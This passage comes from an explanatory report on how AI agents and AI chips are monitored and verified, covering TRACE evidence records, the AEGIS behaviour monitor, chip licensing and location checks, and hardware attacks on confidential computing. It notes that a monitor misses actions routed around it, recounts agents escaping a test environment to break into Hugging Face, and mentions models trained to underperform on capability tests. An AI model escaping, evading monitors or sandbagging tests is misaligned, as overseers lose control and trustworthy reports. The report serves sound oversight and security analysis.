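| Part of the record | Sample value | What a dishonest deployer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A SPIFFE name | Run another copy that produces no records |
| Model | Supplier, version, hash of the weights | Rely on the supplier's word for the hash if the model runs elsewhere |
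| Machine | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | Run an approved program with a known bug |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, mode set to "enforce" | Enforce rules that allow almost anything |
| Data class | "Confidential" | Label the data wrongly beforehand |
| Tool calls | Hash of the transcript, three calls | Act by a route that the transcript doesn't cover |
| Verdict | "Affirming", from a named verifier | Choose a verifier it controls |
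| Public register | Address of the entry | Publish only the favourable records |

One signature covers the whole record, and anyone can check it without contacting the issuer. But the checker also needs the transcript to find out what the three tool calls were, and the rules themselves to judge the policy. A hospital that receives a TRACE record should therefore ask for both documents and confirm that their hashes match those in the record.

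The sample comes from version 0.1, a developer preview that may change in ways that break existing software. A reference program, which runs on Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware, enforces policies where an agent calls tools through the Model Context Protocol. OPAQUE (2026) reports 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks but no tests against an attacker. Automated systems often download the same library many times, so the figure is a poor measure of how many organisations use it. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, a guide to the company's agent governance toolkit, reserves TRACE for users who want hardware proof that outsiders can check offline. It treats a hash-linked software log as sufficient for the EU AI Act's rule on tamper-evident logging.

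It is also unclear who will host the technical work on the standard. OPAQUE's August announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) first repeated this, then added a correction saying that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

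A TRACE record covers only tool calls that pass through the monitored software, so OPAQUE's chief executive goes too far in saying of AI agents that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". OPAQUE motivates TRACE with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents found an unexpected way out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A TRACE record could have shown which policy was in force during that test. But if the agents' way out bypassed the monitored software, the record would not include the break-in.

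### Checking conduct against an authorised job

AEGIS, the system for shared scientific computers in *Attestation is All You Need*, monitors an agent's behaviour at a lower level, in the operating system. It is designed mainly for cases where an honest user's agent has picked up hidden instructions, for example from a poisoned data file.

Before the job starts, the user or administrator approves a profile of permitted behaviour. It lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, limits its running time and data volume, and names the other agents it may share data with. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in the cluster's scheduler. Probes in the operating system's kernel then record when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, makes a connection or starts a program. Once a second, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of these observations and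 sends it to a central verifier. A minor violation slows the agent, while a critical one ends the job and revokes its credentials.

The researchers staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them after about half a second. That delay was mostly the wait for the next bundle, because they started each attack midway through a one-second reporting interval. By then, the agent had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is a very small part of a scan but more than enough for a password or an encryption key. Reporting every tenth of a second cut the delay to 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use from about 0.04% to 0.44%.

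On recorded versions of the same attacks, three conventional defences each caught two of the four, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, partly because it compares agents' actions. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, the verifier can raise an alarm even though each action looks harmless alone. But when the researchers switched off any one of four specialised checks, exactly one attack got through. AEGIS therefore has a check for each attack they staged, but a fifth kind might get past them all. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

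AEGIS also offers little protection against a dishonest deployer. A software collector signs the evidence, and the design assumes that the collector, the kernel and the scheduler are trustworthy. Whoever administers the machine can falsify the collector's input or approve a profile so loose that nothing violates it. The hospitals could use AEGIS on their own machines to catch a hijacked agent, but the software company could not use it to convince them of the company's honesty. To do so, the company would at least have to run the kernel and the collector inside an attested confidential virtual machine and let the hospitals approve the profile.

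## Limits on AI chips set by governments or agreements

A government that limits the training of AI models has to constrain companies that own their chips and may not want to cooperate, and a treaty would have to do the same to states. By contrast, a software company that rents an agent to hospitals may accept monitoring because it wants their business. A chip owner can unplug the network cable, open the case and spend years looking for a way around the limit. The owner also has legitimate secrets, such as training methods, that an inspector should not learn.

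### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned researchers to study. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can encrypt data, sign reports and, with suitable firmware, stop the AI chip from working. A DPU has a similar position on a server's network path but protects the server's owner from an agent, while the guarantee processor protects other people from the owner.

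How strong the enclosure must be depends on what the chips' owner promises. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody opened it, is enough for checking reports of past work. An owner who wants to appear honest can't open thousands of enclosures without leaving traces. But an owner who no longer minds getting caught could break every seal, disable the limits and start training. A promise about future use therefore needs a tamper-responding enclosure, which detects the intrusion and erases the chip's secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. False alarms would be expensive. If they set off 0.1% of enclosures each year,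 an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year.

The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules, which might cap the computation used to train a model, require safety tests during large training runs, or let only certain chips decrypt a model's weights. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states acting together could have the power to change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor could block its chip unless the processor receives an update about every three months, which would keep owners from continuing to use old rules or firmware with known flaws.

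### Permits that run out

Offline licensing is a simpler mechanism, in which a chip works only while it has a valid permit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses it among several options.

1. The chip reports its identity and the value of a counter that can only go up.
2. The regulator signs a permit for that chip, that counter value and a fixed amount of work, such as 30 days at full speed.
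3. The owner loads the permit onto the chip, from a USB stick if necessary.
4. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored at the factory, advances its counter and starts metering its work.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new permit.

The counter prevents the owner from using a permit twice, and the chip's identity prevents the owner from sharing a permit between chips. The mechanism needs no network connection, so even a smuggled chip in a disconnected data centre would stop once its last permit ran out. However, anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited permits.

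Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware might add a basic version to existing chips. Regulators could then renew permits only for owners who supplied evidence of how their chips had been used.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters about an early plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The bill now before Congress does not include that requirement. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose operating licences for advanced processors in 2027.

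### Counting operations

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Eight of them running at full speed for 30 days perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 1/5,000 of the threshold, so the hospitals' fracture model would be far below it. With 100,000 H100s, a company could reach the threshold in under 12 days.

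To measure such a run, the guarantee processors would have to add up their counts and sign the total. Petrie and Aarne give a detailed example of counting operations across many chips. The reports must also identify the model at the start and end of each stage. Otherwise, a company could train a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, save it, and then train the saved copy with another 0.9 × 10^26 while reporting this as a new run. Both reports would give accurate counts, but the model would have used 1.8 × 10^26 operations. Regulators therefore need an unbroken chain of reports from the random starting weights to the finished model. Even then, they would not find a model that a company trained on unmonitored chips and never mentioned.

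A cruder approach is to limit how many chips can exchange data quickly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted connections between chips could enforce this limit. Regulators would not need to know what each cluster computed, but a limit low enough to prevent dangerous training could also prevent large, harmless projects.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers often send them through other countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a check that uses trusted "landmark" servers. Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur sends it a fresh random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server records the round-trip time t. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

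d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the large island at China's southern end, is almost 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

A reply after 30 milliseconds means the chip is at most 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes Shanghai and Beijing. That doesn't show the chip is in China, because a busy network can delay a reply from a chip elsewhere, so the server should repeat the test and use the fastest result. Signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and cables rarely run straight, so landmarks have to be fairly close to the chips. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply also adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance, unless the chip's signing speed is known.

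Smugglers can slow a chip's reply but not speed it up. If they put a relay computer in Malaysia and the chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the relay has to wait at least 17 milliseconds for the chip's signature. To avoid this delay, they would have to extract the chip's signing key and use it on a computer in Malaysia.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system for locating chips by signal delay would probably cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that it provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse. The think tank suggests using signal delay for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A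 chip that stops replying may be broken, switched off or smuggled, and only an inspection can show which.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that customers will use it to show US auditors which chips they have and where those chips are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), cryptographic attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how audits will verify location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track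 GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses signal delay to locate chips, but Nvidia does not seem to have confirmed this.

It is also unclear who receives the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the software does not send data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Nvidia describes a program on the customer's server that streams data to a managed cloud service. In either case, a smuggler can leave the program off. The same article describes servers with Blackwell chips that Gigabyte had made and shipped to a customer in Malaysia, and that were reportedly found in Shanghai. Fleet Intelligence might have revealed that these servers were missing, but only if the Malaysian customer had first registered them.

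The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require these chips to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Infobae reports that inspections, sworn statements from companies or signal checks could each meet the requirement, and that the act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip.

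Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the bill.

| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-responding enclosure | Proposal |
| Offline licensing of AI chips | Proposal |
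| Signed counts of training operations across many chips | Proposal |
| Location checks by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100s |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs; compulsory use abroad announced |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the final defence bill; not yet law |

### Would limits on chips work?

The argument for such limits has four premises.

1. The most capable AI models need large numbers of specialised chips.
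2. Only a few companies can make these chips.
3. The chips can report on their work or refuse it.
4. Owners cannot cheaply defeat these functions.

If all four are true, governments can limit the largest AI projects by regulating a few manufacturers.

O'Gara and colleagues argue that AI training needs specialised chips, citing figures that show the computation in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade. However, better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10^26 operations would after three years permit a model as capable as one that originally needed 8 × 10^26. Some customers have also linked gaming GPUs together for AI training, against Nvidia's terms. Regulators could lower the limit over time, but this would affect more ordinary users.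 The claim that training needs specialised chips is therefore strongest for the most advanced models, and a limit can delay the spread of an ability more easily than prevent it.

The supply of AI chips is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential equipment. But companies already own many chips without guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add these processors to their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their value for frontier training. If work started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding guarantee processors to existing machines or changing the machines' firmware, which would be faster but easier to defeat.

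Limits could also weaken this concentration by driving foreign buyers to other chipmakers. Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA stock*, an article on an investor site, says that Beijing warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its chips and blocked Chinese technology companies from buying its hardware. Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China, so the larger commercial risk lies in countries such as Malaysia. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could help Nvidia keep customers there, because Washington would have less reason to extend its export ban to those countries. This seems plausible because location checks reveal little about a customer's work, but a chip that a foreign government can switch off is much less likely to help Nvidia keep customers.

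Chips are closer to being able to report their location than to enforce complex training rules. Current GPUs can already sign proof of their identity, which is most of what a location check needs. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, still called the act's requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them, although he has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require tracking abroad also makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. For complex training rules, Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can support.

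A chip that can block computations also gives power to whoever controls its updates. A government could shut down rivals' chips, as could a thief with the signing keys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that appeared in only one commercial phone. The comparison is weaker for the act than for flexHEG because, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act's 2025 draft prohibited features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process.

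FlexHEG's main safeguard against such abuse is to require several parties to approve each update. If four of five states must sign, no state can change the rules alone. But any two can block an update by refusing to sign, and if chips stop working unless they are updated every three months, those two states can shut down every chip covered by the agreement. Letting chips continue under the old rules would remove that threat but leave known security flaws unrepaired during a dispute.

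An owner with a good laboratory can try to defeat the mechanisms by attacking the chip or its enclosure. Opening one chip would be of little use, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, so the enclosure only has to make each attack slow and expensive. A software flaw is more dangerous because an owner could exploit it on every chip at once.

Companies can also avoid location checks by renting computing power abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance around export controls. A chip verified to be in Malaysia may still be training a model for a company in Beijing. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses such access. Enforcing it requires cloud companies to identify their customers, which a signal-delay test cannot do.

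### When confidentiality hides a training run

Regulators could ask cloud companies to report large training runs, but confidential computing prevents cloud companies from seeing what their customers do. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days and runs them in confidential mode. The cloud company knows the number of chips and the rental period, so it can calculate a maximum of about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, but it can't tell whether the developer trained one large model, trained fifty small ones or used a finished model to answer customers' questions.

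The same protection can block special monitoring hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot on a server so that it can read the GPU's memory. They note that current confidential computing blocks such access from other companies' devices, so Nvidia might have to change it. According to an unofficial copy of Nvidia's installation notes, Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on systems that are not in confidential mode. If that is correct, a customer who turns on confidential computing to protect model weights loses this way of proving which chips are installed.

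If regulators banned confidential computing for large training runs, valuable weights would be exposed to thieves and to the machines' operators. Privacy-preserving verification is meant to let regulators check training without that exposure. Hardware inside the protected boundary checks the work and releases only an agreed answer. In a flexHEG system, each guarantee processor would count its chip's operations, send the count to the others over an encrypted connection, and help sign a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations". The regulator would not see the exact total, the data or the weights. Both sides would need to inspect the measuring program beforehand, which is why Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design and software to be open source.

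Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if the regulator asks enough questions. Asking whether the true total exceeds a well-chosen threshold halves the range in which it could lie, so ten such questions narrow the range about a thousandfold. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often the regulator can ask them.

Operation counts are relatively easy to check this way because both sides can define them exactly, but dangerous abilities are much harder to check. A protected chip could test a secret model and report only whether its score was below a limit, but the developer might have trained the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues think flexHEG could plausibly check for such training, but that it would be very difficult to do so while keeping the developer's methods private. A regulator worried about this may therefore need to see more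 of the training than the developer wants to reveal.

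## How the hardware protections have been broken

The mechanisms so far, from the hospitals' key server to a regulator's count of training operations, depend on chips that keep their keys secret and their memory private. Researchers have broken both protections on Intel and AMD server processors. The risk to the hospitals depends on the access an attack requires. Any dishonest administrator can carry out an attack that needs only software on the host, but an attack on the wiring requires physical access to the machine.

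### Software on the host

Confidential computing is supposed to withstand an attacker who fully controls the host's software, so an attack that requires only that control breaks its main guarantee. CacheWarp, published in 2023, was the first software-based attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's SEV-SNP, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. It let a malicious host redirect a program inside a confidential virtual machine and gain higher privileges there.

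The same German research centre, CISPA, disclosed a related attack called StackWarp in January 2026. A running program uses a number called the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to return to after each subtask. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) explains that a host administrator could shift this pointer inside a protected virtual machine while running a program on the same processor core. The administrator doesn't have to decrypt the memory, because the shift causes errors in the victim's own program that the administrator can exploit. The researchers recovered a private key from one faulty signature, got past password checks and ran their own code in the victim's kernel. An administrator who did this to the hospitals' virtual machine could read the scans there in plaintext.

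AMD rated StackWarp as medium severity and said the attack requires administrator privileges. This requirement offers little reassurance to customers who bought SEV-SNP to protect against administrators.

These attacks are harder for another tenant because they use controls that only the host has. The tenant would first have to break out of its virtual machine and take over the hypervisor. The cache leaks between partitions of a shared GPU require only a tenant's access, but they reveal much less.

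### Firmware and supply

Microcode is low-level code that determines how a processor carries out instructions. An AMD processor should load only microcode that AMD has signed, but in February 2025 Google disclosed that the signature check used an insecure hash function. A host administrator could therefore load forged microcode, even on a machine running SEV-SNP. Software inside the virtual machine cannot defend against this, because it relies on the processor to execute its instructions correctly.

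Researchers have also broken AMD's SEV-SNP protections through motherboard firmware. AMD's design treats this firmware as untrusted, because the cloud provider controls it, but relied on it to lock some of the chip's memory-routing settings at start-up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a team at ETH Zurich used malicious firmware to stop the processor from setting up the table that controls access to each page of memory. The processor still reported that SEV-SNP had started normally. The attack worked every time and let the host read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

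None of the attacks in this table needs special equipment.

| Attack | Made public | Access needed | AMD processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | Control of the hypervisor | Server processors with SEV-SNP | Microcode update |
| Microcode signature flaw | February 2025 | Administrator rights on the host | Server processors with SEV-SNP | Microcode and firmware updates |
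| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and a shared processor core | Zen 1 to Zen 5 generations | Microcode updates in July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the motherboard firmware | Shown on Zen 5; updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Firmware updates |

An attack from May 2026 is harder to repair. AMD processors sign attestation reports with a key derived from a root secret in the chip and the firmware version, so that a machine with old firmware can't sign as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting this secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors, using only software. Anyone who has the secret can compute the signing key for the newest firmware while running other firmware. Updating the firmware doesn't change the secret, so an up-to-date version number in a report from that chip is now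 weak evidence that the chip is running that version.

The host also gives each virtual machine a description of its hardware, which can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes an attack called BadAML that uses these programs to reach private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on a server with SEV-SNP. Measuring the description before the guest uses it would expose tampering, but only if the customer knows which measurement to expect.

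A chip's maker could break the protections without any of these flaws if it had kept copies of the keys. The same post argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for the processors they ship, and that a government could compel them to hand it over, though its author calls this speculative.

### Watching the memory bus

The cheapest physical attacks exploit a compromise that Intel and AMD made to protect more memory. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers could detect whether encrypted memory had been changed or replaced with old data, but it supported only 512 megabytes. Server versions support up to a terabyte but omit those checks. They also use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

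If a program stores either "fracture" or "no fracture" at the same address for each patient in turn, only two encrypted values appear there. Both look random, but an observer who knows that the first patient had a fracture can work out every later patient's result without the key.

To see this traffic, an attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) described using one to learn which addresses an SGX program was reading, and estimated that the setup cost about $170,000. That price made it easy to dismiss the attack as one that only governments and well-funded laboratories could afford. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 cost far less. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

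| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted traffic | An Intel attestation key, and a program's signing key on AMD |
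| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes to memory | Control of Intel TDX virtual machines, and forged reports |

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, took under 45 minutes to extract a key. The researchers used the key to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham, both reads and changes memory traffic. Intel and AMD processors check at start-up that no two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the interposer creates such a pair only after the check. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers believe stopping the attack would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

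### TEE.fail

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company van Schaik extended the WireTap attack to current servers and disclosed the result on 28 October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the attack at under $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

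Besides the interposer, the attacker needs control of the host's software. The interposer can observe only a small part of the server's memory, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted there. They then had the processor sign something and recorded the encrypted traffic. A signing program looks up a series of precomputed values, and its secret key determines which ones. Deterministic encryption let the researchers recognise each value by its ciphertext, and they worked out the key from the sequence.

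On Intel's processors, the researchers extracted a Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key for each processor, and the processor uses it to certify the keys that sign SGX and TDX attestation reports. The key came from a machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", the highest status. With it, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and forge any report on a computer without a TEE. They forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification as "UpToDate". According to the Ritual employee's post, the attack takes about 15 minutes.

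Chuang and colleagues report extracting an attestation key only from Intel. On AMD, they extracted a signing key that belonged to a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Popular summaries have overstated these results, and the Unmitigated Risk timeline lists attestation keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The AMD result is still serious because Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD added to Zen 5 to stop hypervisors from studying encrypted memory, does not stop someone from reading the encrypted data off the wires. Earlier attacks on ciphertext patterns included HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024.

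Protecting only the attestation key would not be enough on Intel either. The researchers also took a private key directly from a Secret Network program running in SGX and used it to obtain the network's master key, without attacking attestation.

### Borrowing another computer's GPU report

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail as defeating protections from all three chipmakers, including Nvidia. In Nvidia's case, however, the researchers made the GPU's attestation misleading by forging the processor's half of the evidence, without extracting a key from the GPU or reading its memory.

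Nvidia's verification service checks the two chips' reports together, so a forged processor report can defeat the whole check.

1. A dishonest operator uses a stolen Intel key to sign a report that the hospitals' approved program is running in a TDX virtual machine.
2. The operator obtains a genuine report from a confidential GPU in another computer.
3. The hospitals' key server finds both reports valid and sends the key to the scans, encrypted under a public key that the operator chose.
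4. The operator decrypts the scans on an ordinary server.

Chuang and colleagues ran two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software containers in TDX, without any TEE protection, and both still passed Nvidia's attestation. A verifier program in the virtual machine normally checks the GPU, but it can't prevent this because an attacker can forge the processor report to show that the verifier ran.

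Gu and colleagues inspected an H100 from a hostile host and found exposed metadata but no way to read the GPU's data. A dishonest operator with a stolen processor key doesn't need to break into a protected GPU, because the scans never have to enter one.

### Writes that never arrive

TEE.fail's equipment is bulky and has to slow the memory down, which makes it easier to notice. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026 by researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, uses a compact board that runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack in software. The board's $159 cost covers parts at a build quantity of ten, but not assembly or development.

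DDRop exploits the lack of a freshness check, which would confirm that memory contains the latest value written to it. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the hospitals' program changes a field from "yes" to "no". If the interposer makes the memory module discard the change, the processor later reads the old "yes", which still decrypts correctly and so raises no error.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used this to interfere with the tables that determine which memory each TDX virtual machine can reach. In TDX's default mode, they could corrupt another customer's virtual machine until it switched into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The host could then copy the memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, leaving the victim with a clean attestation status.

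Intel also offers a stronger mode with cryptographic integrity checks, which blocks the attack on another customer's virtual machine but still lets attackers change the recorded measurement of one they launched. A virtual machine with a backdoor can therefore pass attestation as the hospitals' approved program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The effect on AMD is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

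The forged report in this case carries a genuine signature from the processor. Nobody has stolen a key, so nobody can revoke one.

### One leaked key against one leaked secret

Suppose the software company runs its scan-reading program on 500 confidential machines. A thief who obtains one machine's disk key can read that machine's disk, but a thief with one processor's attestation key can make a laptop pass as a 501st machine. The key server will then send the laptop the same secrets it sends the other machines, which gives the thief the model weights if all the machines use the same key for them.

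The thief could also use the attestation key to deceive services that have never dealt with the hospitals, because any service that accepts reports from genuine Intel processors would accept the laptop. An issuer of agent credentials could give the laptop a valid identity, and the thief could sign false guardrail proofs or audit scores for systems that rely on the same kind of report. After the theft is discovered, nobody can easily tell which of the chip's earlier reports were real.

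Location checks based on signal delay also fail if a smuggler extracts a chip's signing key. TEE.fail shows that such keys can be extracted from Intel server processors, but it does not show this for the GPUs that export rules cover.

### Revocation, updates and records of location

Intel could revoke a processor's certificate once it learned that the key had been stolen, and verifiers with a current revocation list would then reject that processor's reports. But a thief can avoid detection by using the key rarely and telling nobody. Revoking the certificates of all vulnerable processors would stop the thief but also shut out honest customers, whose replacement machines would have the same weakness until Intel changes the design.

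Firmware updates are the main remedy for software attacks, as long as the hospitals also set their key server to refuse older versions. To protect the most sensitive virtual machines from StackWarp, CISPA's researchers also suggest temporarily switching off hyperthreading, the feature that lets two programs share a processor core.

Updates do not remove the weakness behind the bus attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption circuit through microcode. They recommend recording where trusted processors physically are. A key server could then accept only listed processors in secure buildings, so an attacker would need access to one of those instead of any second-hand server bought online.

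Ordinary attestation does not supply this information. The Ritual employee's post compares what the three largest cloud companies offered at the time of writing.

| Company | What shows that the machine is in its data centre | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nothing for ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines | Anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get a similar report |
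| Microsoft | A certificate from Azure for a virtual TPM | Customers can't match Microsoft's published code to the version that is running |
| AWS | AWS signs every Nitro report | The customer has to trust AWS for everything |

Intel has published a standard called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A factory reset gives the processor a new identifier and cancels old endorsements, so keys stolen under the old identifier won't satisfy a verifier that requires a current endorsement. According to the post, the tools for the standard had not yet shipped. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes another way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre.

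Location also matters when no key has leaked. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested connections, which combine attestation with the encryption used for web traffic. An attacker could divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A key server that also checks the identity of the particular machine would be more likely to detect the diversion.

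An endorsement is only the operator's claim about its own building. It protects the hospitals from a stranger with a stolen key, but not from an operator who signs the endorsement and then fits an interposer. Using several operators helps detect false results, because one honest operator will disagree with the rest, but each operator that handles the scans is another place where they could leak.

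### Laboratory machines and live services

All the attacks in the two tables work on processors that customers can buy, and the Intel and AMD machines in TEE.fail had current protections. However, the researchers controlled the machines they attacked, and none of their published accounts describes a theft from a customer in a large cloud company's data centre.

WireTap and TEE.fail came closest to live services. WireTap describes joining Secret's test network and demonstrates its attack against three other blockchain networks. TEE.fail describes using forgery to gain access to a non-production copy of BuilderNet, which assembles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. The live service handles millions of dollars a month, and the paper shows that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

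These networks were exposed because they let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere. An attacker could buy a server and work on it at home, whereas a technician in a guarded data centre would have to install an interposer without anyone noticing. This difference makes attacks on large cloud companies less likely, but it gives little assurance about a small operator that owns its building and employs the guards.

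### The dispute over physical access

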